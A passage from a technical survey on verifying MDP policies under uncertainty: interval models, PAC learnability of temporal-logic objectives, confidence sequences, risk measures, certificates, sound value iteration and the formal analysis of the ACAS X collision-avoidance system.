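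The robot's guaranteed success probability is 0.851 on the direct route and 0.901 × 0.911 ≈ 0.821 on the charger route. The robust policy therefore takes the direct route, although the charger route has the higher estimated success probability. With 95% confidence, the true MDP belongs to the set and the direct route succeeds with probability at least 0.851. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an upper bound of 0.999 on any policy's success probability.

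If the frequencies stay the same, the robust policy switches to the charger route after about 13,400 trials of each action. Proving that the charger route is better takes about 140,000 trials of each, because its lower bound must exceed the upper bound of the direct route. Hoeffding's inequality gives wider intervals than necessary for probabilities near 0 or 1. For 900 successes in 1,000 trials, it gives a 95% interval from 0.857 to 0.943, while the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, runs from 0.880 to 0.918.

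For the board game with the raven, the same calculation with Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 3,550 throws are enough to estimate all six face probabilities to within the 1/36 that Volk and colleagues allowed, with 95% confidence. The interval model also allows the die to have a different bias in every state of the game, which a single real die can't have, so the model's range of winning probabilities is wider than necessary.

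### Small errors over many steps

Estimation errors add up over a run. If a robot crashes with probability 0.002 per step but the model's estimate is 0.001, the predicted probability of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.368, while the true probability is 0.135.

*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) bounds the effect of errors in the estimated transition probabilities. If every estimate is within ε/(N · T) of the true probability, where N is the number of states and T the number of steps, then the probability of satisfying the formula within T steps is off by at most ε. This holds for every policy and every formula. A longer formula needs a larger automaton and more computing time, but it doesn't need more accurate transition estimates unless it also requires a longer horizon.

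Their guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy is within a stated error ε of the best one. The algorithm counts a state as known once it has enough observations of every action there. It merges all other states into one and treats reaching it as a success. The policy therefore either performs nearly optimally or soon visits an unknown state, which provides new data. The number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the model, 1/ε, 1/δ and T.

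The user has to supply T, the time by which the best policy has nearly reached its final success probability. Fu and Topcu suggest estimating an upper bound or increasing T step by step.

In their example with eight states and T = 15, the algorithm stopped after 55,321 steps for a total error of 0.05, after 136,403 for 0.02 and after 274,968 for 0.01. These step counts are too low for the promised confidence. The printed rule for calling a transition known multiplies the variance of the estimate by a critical value, but a confidence interval uses the standard deviation. For a total error of 0.01, a transition with probability 0.5 needs about 18,000 observations under the printed rule and about 1.2 billion under the correct one. The step counts also grow in proportion to 1/ε, as expected under the printed rule, instead of 1/ε², as expected under the correct one.

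The learned policies were nevertheless good. The largest actual error was 0.00445, because the bound assumes that all errors point in the same direction.

### Looking at the data more than once

Later methods, known as statistical model checking, sample the MDP, build an interval MDP, and solve it for a lower and an upper bound. If the bounds are too far apart, they repeat the process with more data.

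According to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026), most published versions of this loop have an invalid proof. These versions compute 95% intervals in every round as though it were the only one, but with just two rounds the chance of at least one wrong interval can already approach 10%. The loop also stops when the result looks precise enough, so the data influence which interval it reports. Kueffner et al. prove that for standard intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson's, the true probability can fall outside the interval at some point with probability 1 if the number of rounds is unlimited.

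One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the rounds. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger did this in 2019 by halving the share each round. The tenth round then gets only δ/1,024, which makes the interval much wider. If round i instead gets a share proportional to 1/i², the tenth round gets about δ/164.

Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. One construction works like a series of bets against a candidate probability q. The gambler starts with capital 1 and, before each observation, uses the earlier data to assign a probability to each possible outcome. After the observation, the gambler multiplies the capital by the probability assigned to the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's probability under q. If q is correct, the game is fair, so the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the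 probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. For 95% confidence, the method discards q as soon as the capital exceeds 20. The remaining values form the interval.

For 400 heads in 1,000 coin tosses, a gambler who starts with no preference among the possible probabilities gets an interval from 0.346 to 0.455. A Clopper-Pearson interval, which requires fixing the number of tosses at 1,000 in advance, runs from about 0.37 to 0.43. The gambler's interval is about 1.8 times as wide because it allows checking after every toss.

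The most efficient method in their experiments tests the whole distribution over next states at once and directly bounds the average value that robust value iteration needs. They report that the best method for each model needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the 2019 method, which they had to reimplement because the original code didn't divide the confidence correctly. The single best method overall needs about 38 times fewer samples than the 2019 method.

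The benchmark models have between 62 and 345,120 states. On a FireWire protocol model with 14,824 states, the methods that finished within two minutes needed between about 123,000 and 7.2 million samples to reach a tolerance of 0.05 with 90% confidence. Some other targets were very loose. For one wireless network model with 189,703 states, the tolerance was 0.9, which makes an estimate of a probability almost worthless.

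If the dataset is fixed, the repeated-checking problem does not arise. Kueffner and colleagues say that a 2025 paper by Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft gives better intervals for that case.

The parametric models from the earlier synthesis methods involve a further approximation. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) fits a function to the satisfaction probability at sampled parameter values. If simulation estimates these probabilities to within 0.02 and the function fits the estimates to within 0.03, the combined error margin is 0.05. The guarantee covers all but a small share of the parameter values, so it can miss a narrow range of bad values.

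### Why most temporal formulas are not PAC-learnable

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that no learning algorithm can give a PAC guarantee for most LTL formulas in an unrestricted environment. Under their definition of a PAC guarantee, the number of samples required can depend only on the desired error and confidence, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions.

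Their counterexample consists of two MDPs. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to the goal with a small probability p, the other leads to a dead end with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The two MDPs differ only in which action can lead to the goal. The best policy reaches the goal with probability 1 by repeating that action, but an agent that has never seen either action leave the starting state can't tell which one it is.

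With a million samples and p = 10⁻⁸, the agent has about a 1% chance of seeing an informative transition, and otherwise it has to guess. For any fixed number of samples, there is a p small enough that the agent will probably not see an informative transition. The same problem arises for the formula G ¬crash if the dead end is a crash.

The proof extends this construction to every formula that no fixed number of steps can decide in every run. "Reach the goal within ten steps" is learnable because ten steps always decide it, but F goal, G ¬crash and G F a are not learnable. Alur and colleagues independently published a weaker version of the theorem in 2021.

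The theorem still allows learning in a particular environment. An agent that keeps trying every action in every state will eventually see all possible transitions, and its estimates will converge, but it can't know in advance when to stop.

Additional knowledge can restore a guarantee:

- A known lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities allows the agent to rule out unseen transitions. If the bound is 0.001, about 4,600 trials without a certain transition rule it out with 99% confidence. If it is one in a million, this takes 4.6 million trials.
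- A known time T by which the best policy has nearly reached its final value turns the task into a finite one, as in Fu and Topcu's theorem. Kueffner and colleagues point out that general bounds on such times are exponential in the size of the MDP.
- A known list of possible transitions, without their probabilities, is enough for the method of Kueffner and colleagues. Its bounds eventually become as narrow as required, but nobody can limit the number of samples in advance, because a robot may wait arbitrarily long before anything informative happens.

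A learner can also change the objective by converting an LTL formula into rewards. Several methods do this with a discount factor or similar parameter, and their policies become optimal for the formula as the parameter approaches a limit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes the limit as unreachable and the rewards as proxies. It also reports that Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to the first such translation, which Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2014.

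Even with a correct translation, discounting can make the robot learn the wrong route. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 at the goal, with a discount factor of 0.98 per step. The direct route is worth 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 and the charger route is worth 0.912 × 0.98² ≈ 0.876, so the learner chooses the direct route, which is more likely to fail. With a discount factor above about 0.987 it would choose the charger route, but this threshold depends on probabilities that it has yet to learn.

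The 2023 paper also shows that an objective is PAC-learnable if runs that agree for long enough always have nearly the same value. Discounted rewards between 0 and 1 meet this condition. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, two runs that agree for 149 steps differ in value by less than 0.01. F goal does not meet the condition, because two runs can agree for any finite number of steps and still have the values 0 and 1.

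Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi published a PAC algorithm for general LTL objectives in 2024. Its sample size depends on how quickly a policy satisfies the formula, so it does not contradict the impossibility theorem. Kueffner and colleagues list its proof among those that reuse the same confidence parameter in every round.

### Risk aversion as protection against model error

An interval model accounts for estimation error explicitly. A risk measure may also provide some protection against it, because the performance of a policy that guards against bad outcomes should degrade less if those outcomes are more common than estimated. For CVaR, this protection can be described exactly.

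Let outcome i have cost xᵢ and probability pᵢ. Replace these probabilities with others, rᵢ, that also add up to 1 and satisfy rᵢ ≤ pᵢ/q. For the worst tenth, q = 0.1, so no outcome may become more than ten times as likely. For any number η,

Σ rᵢxᵢ = η + Σ rᵢ(xᵢ − η) ≤ η + Σ rᵢ · max(xᵢ − η, 0) ≤ η + (1/q) · Σ pᵢ · max(xᵢ − η, 0).

Minimizing the last expression over η gives Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, so no permitted reweighting can produce a mean cost above the CVaR. One reweighting reaches the CVaR by raising the probabilities of the highest-cost outcomes to their limits until the total is 1. CVaR is therefore the highest mean cost over all permitted reweightings. For the gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.05, the probability of a loss can rise to 0.5, which gives a mean of 75, the same CVaR as before.

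A policy with a CVaR of 75 over the worst tenth thus has a true mean cost of at most 75, even if the model understates the probability of every bad outcome by a factor of up to ten. Several kinds of error fall outside this guarantee:

- The model may omit an outcome. Ten times zero is still zero, so no CVaR level protects against a hazard that the model does not contain.
- The costs themselves may be wrong. If the loss is 1,500 instead of 150, reweighting doesn't help.
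- Small errors can multiply within a run. If a crash requires three independent faults and each has probability 0.03 instead of 0.01, the crash is 27 times as likely as in the model.
- The guarantee covers the mean and not the CVaR itself. If the true probability of the loss is 0.10 instead of 0.05, the CVaR rises from 75 to 150.

The first gap matters most for models built from data. Suppose 1,000 trials produce no crash, and a crash has a cost of 1,000. A model that uses the observed frequencies has a CVaR of 0 at every level. A 95% confidence bound still allows a crash probability of up to 0.3%, and therefore a mean cost of up to 3. For rare events, an interval model can account for estimation errors that CVaR does not capture.

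Nested coherent risk measures permit reweighting at every step. Bäuerle and Glauner prove that, under technical conditions, minimising nested coherent risk is equivalent to minimising the expected total cost against an opponent who picks the worst permitted distribution at each step. With CVaR over the worst tenth, the opponent can multiply the probability of a ten-step run by up to 10¹⁰. This is why the nested CVaR in the ten-step example equalled a total that occurs once in ten billion runs.

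CPT can't be interpreted as a worst-case mean over a set of models. If the set includes the original model, the worst case can't be better than the original mean, but CPT's value can be. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for losses gives a probability of 0.9 a weight of about 0.775. With linear utility and no loss aversion, a 90% chance of losing 100 therefore counts as a loss of about 77.5, although the mean loss is 90. Subadditivity also requires a concave weighting function, and this one isn't concave, so no set of models could reproduce CPT as a worst-case mean. A planner who uses CPT because it overweights rare disasters gets no protection if the disaster is likely.

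### More data for the tail

Risk measures also take more data to estimate than averages do. Suppose a failed run has a loss of 1 and a successful run has a loss of 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the mean loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 runs. CVaR over the worst tenth of runs is ten times the failure probability, as long as that probability is below 0.1. Estimating CVaR to the same accuracy therefore requires estimating the failure probability to within 0.005, which takes about 73,800 runs.

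CPT can require even more runs, because its weighting functions are steep near zero. With the 2018 weighting function, a one-in-a-thousand event has a weight of 0.058. There is a 37% chance that the event never occurs in 1,000 runs, in which case its estimated weight is 0.

For Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for gains, the repaired error bound for static CPT has an exponent of 0.61. The error in an observed distribution shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Dividing the guaranteed CPT error by ten therefore takes about 1,900 times as many runs, compared with 100 times as many for a mean. This rate is the worst case, and the true error may fall faster if no important probability is close to 0 or 1.

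### Checking a trained network

A neural network can represent a policy for a model with too many states to list an action for each. Training doesn't bound how often the policy fails, but the trained network is a fixed function from states to actions, so it induces a Markov chain.

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) build this chain directly in the tool *COOL-MC*. The tool starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action, and adds only the states that this action can reach. It repeats this for every new state until none are left, and then the model checker Storm computes the probability of satisfying the specification. The network's internal structure doesn't matter, because the tool only needs its outputs. If each query takes a millisecond, querying a million states takes about 17 minutes. The main limit is the number of states that the policy can reach, which may be much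 smaller than the number in the full MDP.

The finished chain also gives a distribution over outcomes, from which an engineer can compute the CVaR or static CPT value, even if training maximised only an average reward.

This method doesn't work for continuous states such as positions and speeds, because there are infinitely many of them. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) divides the state space into regions and computes which actions the network might choose in each one. The result is an interval MDP, but its intervals come from grouping states instead of from limited data. Suppose the network steers left in part of a region, with a crash probability of 0.02, and right in the rest, with a crash probability of 0.05. The analysis then shows only that the probability lies between 0.02 and 0.05. Splitting the region where the network changes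 its choice narrows the range but makes the model larger.

Another possibility is to replace the large policy with a small one. For the board game, Volk and colleagues first extracted a decision tree with 15 layers from the computed policy. They then added tests for which fruit had the most pieces left and searched for a small tree that met the requirement, which they found within a minute. Its main rule is to pick the fruit with the most pieces left. A person can read this policy, and the model checker can check it in the same way.

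### Certificates instead of a full model

A certificate proves a bound on the crash probability without computing the probability itself. It is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every crash state, and doesn't increase on average when the policy takes a step. Ville's inequality, which also underlies the confidence sequences, then implies that the probability of ever crashing from state s is at most V(s).

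For the robot's charger route, let V be 0.10 at the junction, 0.05 at the charger, 0 at the goal and 1 at the crash. From the junction, the average next value is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975, which is below 0.10. From the charger, it is 0.04, which is below 0.05. The crash probability from the junction is therefore at most 0.10. Its exact value is 0.088, and using the exact values at every state would give the tightest certificate. These are the same inequalities as in the linear program for reachability.

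For continuous systems, the certificate can be a neural network. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train a policy and a certificate together. Training enforces the certificate's conditions only at sampled points, so a separate program checks them over the whole state space. It evaluates a grid of points and uses a bound on the functions' slopes to cover the gaps. If a condition fails at a point, the method adds that point to the training data and resumes training.

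As in parameter synthesis, the final proof depends only on the check, and a failed search proves nothing. The grid limits the method to systems with few dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, two dimensions need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

### Testing by simulation

Without a model of the states and transitions, an engineer can still test a policy by keeping it unchanged and running it many times. After 1,000 independent runs without a crash, the crash probability per run is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The test runs must resemble actual use, and each must be short enough to observe completely.

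The engineer must also choose the policy before the test. If the engineer tests 100 candidate policies for 1,000 runs each and reports one that never crashed, the limit rises to about 0.76%, because any of the 100 might have avoided a crash by chance. An interval model avoids this problem because its intervals bound the transition probabilities themselves, so they hold for every policy at once, including one trained on the same data.

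### Reinforcement learning for prospect theory

*Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2016) optimises the static CPT value without a model. Its method simulates a batch of runs under the current policy, sorts the total rewards, and applies the weighting functions to the observed frequencies. To find how to improve the policy, the method changes all parameters slightly in a random direction, re-estimates the CPT value, and uses the difference to estimate the slope. The paper demonstrates the method on traffic signals.

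Small batches produce a systematic error that averaging does not remove. Suppose a reward of 1 occurs with probability 0.01, which has a weight of 0.055 under Tversky and Kahneman's function for gains. In a batch of ten runs, the reward usually doesn't occur and its estimated weight is 0, but occasionally it occurs once and the estimate is 0.186. The average estimate over many batches is about 0.018, a third of the correct value. The batches must therefore grow during training for the estimates to converge.

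The convergence theorem for this slope-based method applies in the limit of infinitely many updates and doesn't guarantee a global optimum. When training stops, the user has a policy but no bound on how far it is from the best one. The grid algorithm of Brihaye and colleagues provides such a bound, but needs a known MDP with few outcomes. If a model exists, a practical combination would be to train the policy by simulation and then compute its CPT value on the induced chain. That value would be a proven lower bound on the best possible value, as it is for policies from the convex-concave procedure.

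### After retraining

Each check of a trained policy applies only to the network weights that were checked. A small update to the weights can change the chosen action in a state where two actions had nearly equal scores. If the robot switches from the charger route to the direct one after an update, its crash probability rises from 0.088 to 0.10, and the policy no longer meets a limit of 0.09.

The engineer doesn't always have to repeat the whole analysis. For a deterministic policy, the engineer can query the new network in every state of the old chain. If all the actions are the same, the new chain is identical and the old result still holds. If any action differs, the robot may reach states that the old chain didn't contain, and the tool has to explore those too. A certificate may also remain valid after an update, but only if the new policy satisfies the same inequalities everywhere.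 A network that keeps learning during use would need such a check after every update, before the new weights control the robot.

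## From a verified policy to a working system

A model checker proves that a policy satisfies a formula in a model. The proof applies to the machine that runs the policy only if further assumptions hold, any one of which can fail while the others hold. The formula must express what the user wanted, the model's states must contain everything relevant, and the sensors must report the right state. The solver must compute correctly, the software must run the policy the solver produced, and the environment must behave as the model allows.

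### The formula, the states and the sensors

A policy can satisfy a formula in a way nobody intended. G ¬crash holds with probability 1 for a robot that never leaves its parking place. G (request → F reply) holds if no request ever arrives, so a server can satisfy it by refusing all connections. The proof is correct in both cases, so checking it again does not reveal the mistake. It is more useful to use the model checker to compute other properties of the same policy, such as the probability that a request ever arrives, and to read through the policy's most likely runs.

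A model can have the wrong states even if every transition probability is right on average. Suppose a delivery robot makes ten trips a day, and the floor is wet on one day in ten. The robot bumps into something on 10% of trips on wet days and never on dry days, which averages to 1% of all trips. A model that leaves out whether the floor is wet gives every trip an independent 1% chance of a bump.

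| | Model without the floor | Actual days |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of bumps per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Days with at least one bump | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| CVaR, worst hundredth of days | 1.44 | 2.85 |

The simplified model gives the correct mean but only half the true CVaR, because it omits the clustering of bumps. A state abstraction that is good enough for a risk-neutral planner can therefore be inadequate for a risk-sensitive one. Comparing the predicted distribution over whole days with the robot's logs exposes the error, whereas checking the frequency of bumps per trip does not, since the model gets that frequency right. If the robot can observe the state of the floor, the modeller can then add it to the model.

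Sensor errors are especially harmful when a policy has memory. In the cul-de-sac version of the robot problem, the policy uses one bit to remember the visit to the charger and succeeds with probability 0.855. Suppose the sensor falsely reports contact with the charger on 4% of visits. The bit then stays wrong for the rest of the run. The automaton still accepts these runs, but the true probability of satisfying the formula is 0.96 × 0.855 ≈ 0.821.

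Repeated readings help only if their errors are independent. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes an aircraft sensor whose errors in estimating another aircraft's bearing persist over time, so averaging a few seconds of readings removes less of the error than one might expect.

A partially observable MDP can include such errors in the model. Volk and colleagues study a variant of their board game in which another player steals random fruit before the start. The best policy that knows the exact state wins with probability 0.6657, while the best policy that uses only the players' observations wins with probability 0.6599. The difference is small here, but verifying the partially observable model takes significantly longer.

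### Why value iteration can stop too early

Value iteration usually stops when a round changes the values by less than a chosen tolerance. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that this tolerance, by default 10⁻⁶ in most probabilistic model checkers, has no general relation to the remaining error. In their example, one action reaches the goal with probability 0.1, fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the same state. Another route reaches the goal with probability 0.4. The computed value rises from 0.1 to 0.18, then to 0.4 and 0.42. With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm stops at 0.42 because the last change was only 0.02, even though the true value is 0.5.

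A smaller tolerance doesn't solve the problem for every model. Suppose the model is just the loop, with success and failure each having probability 5 × 10⁻⁷. The first round raises the value from 0 to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than the tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so the algorithm stops and reports almost 0 instead of the correct value, 0.5. If it measures the change relative to the current value, it runs for nearly 700,000 rounds but still stops at about 0.25.

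Most benchmark models converge much faster than this, but the tolerance can matter for them too. When Volk and colleagues loosened Storm's precision setting from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, the computed winning probability in the board game fell from 0.6314 to 0.5815, so a requirement of at least 0.6 would have appeared to fail.

Interval iteration adds a second calculation that starts from above. For the loop in Hartmanns and Kaminski's example, the upper values are 1, 0.9, 0.82, 0.756 and, after ten rounds, 0.554. The lower value is 0.479 by then, so the true value lies between 0.479 and 0.554. The algorithm stops when the gap is small enough, and the error is no larger than the gap.

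The upper bound can stay above the true value if the model has end components. For example, if the robot can wait at the junction, an upper bound of 1 there never falls. Interval iteration therefore first merges each end component into a single state and removes the actions that stay inside it.

Optimistic value iteration needs no such preparation. It iterates from below, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and tests the guess with further rounds. If a round raises none of the guessed values, all of them are proven upper bounds. In the example, the value 0.42 leads to a guess of 0.47, which the next round raises to 0.476, so the guess fails and the algorithm continues from below. Later, the value 0.474 leads to a guess of 0.524, which falls to 0.519.

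These arguments assume exact arithmetic, but model checkers normally round. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding can widen the interval but cannot exclude the true value. They prove the method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and extend the proof to low-level code that runs about as fast as existing tools.

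Kohlen and colleagues also show why a proof on paper may not be enough. The published pseudocode for *Sound Value Iteration*, another method with guaranteed bounds, has an omission that affects only one of 78 benchmark models. An implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards in the model checker mcsta fails to converge on some inputs.

### Certificates for individual results

Verifying a whole model checker is a large task, and any change to its code can require new proofs. A certificate instead lets a small, separate program check each result. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) presents certificates for upper and lower bounds and describes how they were added to Storm.

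For an upper bound on the maximum probability, the certificate lists one number per state. The checker applies the Bellman equation once and confirms that no number rises. The crash certificate for the robot's charger route uses the same kind of inequality.

A lower bound needs extra information because of loops. If the robot may wait at the junction, x = 1 satisfies the junction's inequality x ≤ max(0.90, 0.912, x), although no policy reaches the goal with probability 1. The certificate therefore gives each state a distance to the goal, counting only actions that support the claimed value. Waiting is the only action that supports the value 1, and it never brings the robot closer to the goal, so the distance is infinite and the checker rejects the claim. The charger route supports the value 0.912 and gives a distance of 2, so the checker accepts that claim.

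Ordinary rounding often makes certificates invalid, because an error in a number's last digit can violate an inequality. Chatterjee and colleagues reduce this problem by using directed rounding and making smaller changes in each iteration. Using their best floating-point variant together with an exact method, they solved and certified about 90% of the benchmark problems. Producing certificates typically took up to four times as long as solving alone, and usually exceeded the 15-minute limit for models with more than ten million states.

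The certificate checker is itself formally verified and uses exact fractions. However, the translation from the user's model description to the MDP is unverified, as are the programs that export and read the files. If Storm translates the description incorrectly, a valid certificate can prove a correct statement about the wrong MDP.

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to temporal logic requirements, including several at once. For example, one policy may have to serve every request with probability above 0.9 and keep the probability of failure below 0.01. The certificates also cover the decomposition into end components and can prove that no policy meets all the requirements. In September 2026, *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* addressed certificates for models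 with unknown parameters, and *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* addressed them for games against an opponent.

Certified probabilities can also bound the static risk of a fixed policy, since the outcome probabilities determine that risk. If the certificates show that the probability of a 150-euro loss is between 0.0499 and 0.0501, the CVaR over the worst tenth is between 74.85 and 75.15 euros. CPT can magnify tiny errors in the probabilities. Under the weighting function of the 2018 method, a probability known only to lie between 0 and 10⁻⁶ could have a weight between 0 and about 0.005.

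### The running code and its environment

The machine must also execute the policy that the solver computed. According to Volk and colleagues, Storm stores a policy as one number per state, which gives the chosen action's position in that state's list of actions. A program that lists the actions in a different order will run a different policy. At the robot's junction, this mistake would replace the charger route with the direct one.

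To catch such errors, an engineer can check the finished program the same way one checks a trained network, on the Markov chain that its answers induce. This check does not cover timing. If the program takes longer than one time step to answer, the action arrives in a later state than the one it was chosen for.

No calculation on the model can prove that the real environment will keep to the model's assumptions. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models reach real organisations. Monitoring during use can reveal some false assumptions. Observing a transition that is impossible under the model refutes the model at once. If only the probabilities are wrong, the betting method behind confidence sequences can accumulate evidence against the model. But monitoring may not reveal an error until the accident that the policy was meant to prevent has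 happened.

### ACAS X, an aircraft system based on an MDP

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its predecessor, TCAS, uses handwritten rules based on straight-line projections. According to Katz and colleagues, simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots respond. But it produces many unnecessary alerts in dense traffic, and the effects of small changes to its rules can be hard to predict.

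ACAS X replaces the rules with a table computed from an MDP. For vertical manoeuvres, the state has five variables: the height difference, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until horizontal separation is lost. The model includes random accelerations of the intruder and random delays in the pilot's response. A collision has a very high cost, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a smaller one. Dynamic programming works backwards from the loss of horizontal separation and stores the expected cost of each action in each state.

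ACAS X is risk-neutral because its optimisation minimises expected cost and applies no risk measure such as CVaR or CPT, although the large collision cost makes it cautious. It is an example of a deployed kind of MDP policy that has been formally analysed, but it does not test the risk-sensitive methods.

During flight, the exact state is unknown, so the system keeps a set of weighted possible states and averages each action's stored value over them. Suppose the intruder is above with probability 0.7 and below with probability 0.3. If the table assigns a cost of 100 to flying towards the intruder and 10 to flying away from it, climbing has an average cost of 73 and descending 37, so the system advises a descent. This method, called QMDP, values actions as though all uncertainty disappeared after the next step. A table that is optimal for the MDP may therefore not be optimal in a system with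 real sensors.

### What model checking found

von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, studied an earlier published version of ACAS X because they did not have access to the current one. Existing tools could not handle the problem well, so they wrote their own probabilistic model checker. Their model covers the last 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. In each second, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory begins to follow it with probability 1/6, so about 16% of pilots have still not responded after ten seconds.

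A near mid-air collision means that the two aircraft are within 100 feet vertically when they lose horizontal separation. The table shows the highest probability of each event from any of the initial states:

| Event | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 6.92 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Near mid-air collision, given that the pilot always responds immediately | 2.30 × 10⁻⁸ |
| No advisory although the chance of a near collision is above 10% | 0.3% |

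The first two values differ by a factor of about 30,000, so in this model almost all near collisions involve a late pilot response or none. Improving the pilots' response could therefore matter more than improving the table.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also examined likely sequences of events that end in a near collision despite an immediate response. In one, the intruder climbs towards the other aircraft, and ACAS X advises a descent. At that moment, the intruder's climb begins to slow, and the two aircraft end up 100 feet apart. A simulation could easily miss such a rare combination.

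The third event in the table came from a gap in the computed policy. When the aircraft are at nearly the same height and only about 12 seconds away, the policy can recommend no manoeuvre because neither climbing nor descending is likely to help. That is optimal for the chosen costs, but the costs did not express everything the designers wanted from the display. The display would then show the pilot "clear of conflict", which von Essen and Giannakopoulou consider potentially misleading.

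Another problem was the split advisory, where the system issues an alert, withdraws it and soon issues another. The costs penalised an immediate reversal from climb to descend, but not one with a short pause in between. A temporal logic formula can describe the whole sequence, so the model checker could search for it.

The results depend on the grid that replaces continuous heights and speeds. As von Essen and Giannakopoulou refined the grid, the estimated probability of a near collision fell. This suggests that the coarse grid overestimates the danger, though they note that the trend does not guarantee it. Genin, Schmidt and colleagues later analysed ACAS X on a Markov chain in *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016), again computing the probabilities of chosen events and the most likely sequences that lead to them.

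### Proving that an advisory is safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used a different model, with continuous motion and no probabilities. They worked with the ACAS X team on run 13, a version whose two tables contain about 699,000 and 38 million points. For each advisory, they derived a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory cannot lead to a near collision. They proved the regions safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera and then compared them with the advisories in the table.

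In a simplified case, both aircraft are level at the same height, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot may take 5 seconds to respond. Accelerating to that rate at a quarter of gravity takes another 3.1 seconds, during which the aircraft gains about 39 feet. Climbing the remaining 61 of the required 100 feet takes 2.4 seconds. If the aircraft stays level during the pilot's delay, the whole maneuver takes about 10.6 seconds, and the advisory comes too late if the other aircraft is less than 10.6 seconds away.

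The proof assumes exact sensors, an intruder with constant velocity, and a pilot's own aircraft that does not turn. Jeannin and colleagues defend this as a useful minimum, since most aircraft fly straight most of the time. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) addresses the restriction on the intruder's velocity and treats the encounter as a game.

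Where the table's advisory was outside the safe region, Jeannin and colleagues reported it to the developers as a possible counterexample. Such an advisory would not necessarily lead to a collision, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a second later, which their model does not require. The comparison also leaves out the costs that the system adds in flight, for example near the ground. Since ACAS X interpolates between table points, safe advisories at neighbouring points do not by themselves prove that the advisory between them is safe.

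### Testing, approval and status

Testing the table on the MDP used to compute it cannot expose errors in that MDP, so the developers also tested ACAS X on separate models of air traffic. Katz and colleagues describe models fitted to nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States. If a near collision has probability 10⁻⁹, ordinary simulation needs billions of encounters for a reliable estimate. Importance sampling simulates dangerous encounters more often and corrects the estimate for this bias. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) instead uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failures, and applies this method to ACAS X prototypes.

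Flight tests found problems that remained after modeling. In two major tests of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, crews flew 279 scripted encounters. The developers used the data to correct performance problems and the simulation. A nine-month evaluation on ordinary flights led to changes in the traffic-alert logic and tracking algorithms. These tests covered few dangerous situations, but they included real sensors and pilots.

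On 20 September 2018, the US standards organisation RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard to replace TCAS. The current standard for ACAS Xa is DO-385A, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has issued an order with instructions for manufacturers on building compliant equipment. As of October 2025, US rules still required TCAS on large aircraft. The two systems can coordinate their advisories. When either system issues an advisory to manoeuvre, it also broadcasts a report, which researchers and regulators use to look for problems.

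Aviation regulators require more than a proof before they approve such a system. RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, first agree on the required performance, the tests and the decision logic, which the ACAS X standard gives as program code. Regulators then approve the equipment, its installation on each aircraft type and the procedures for pilots and controllers. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou intended their analysis as one input to this process.

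DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to the airborne software standard DO-178C, allows manufacturers to use formal proofs as evidence in place of some tests. Such a proof can show that software meets its requirements, but not that an MDP describes air traffic correctly. ACAS X's fixed table made it easier to assess than a learning system. Katz and colleagues expect that certifying systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes.

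### Shields

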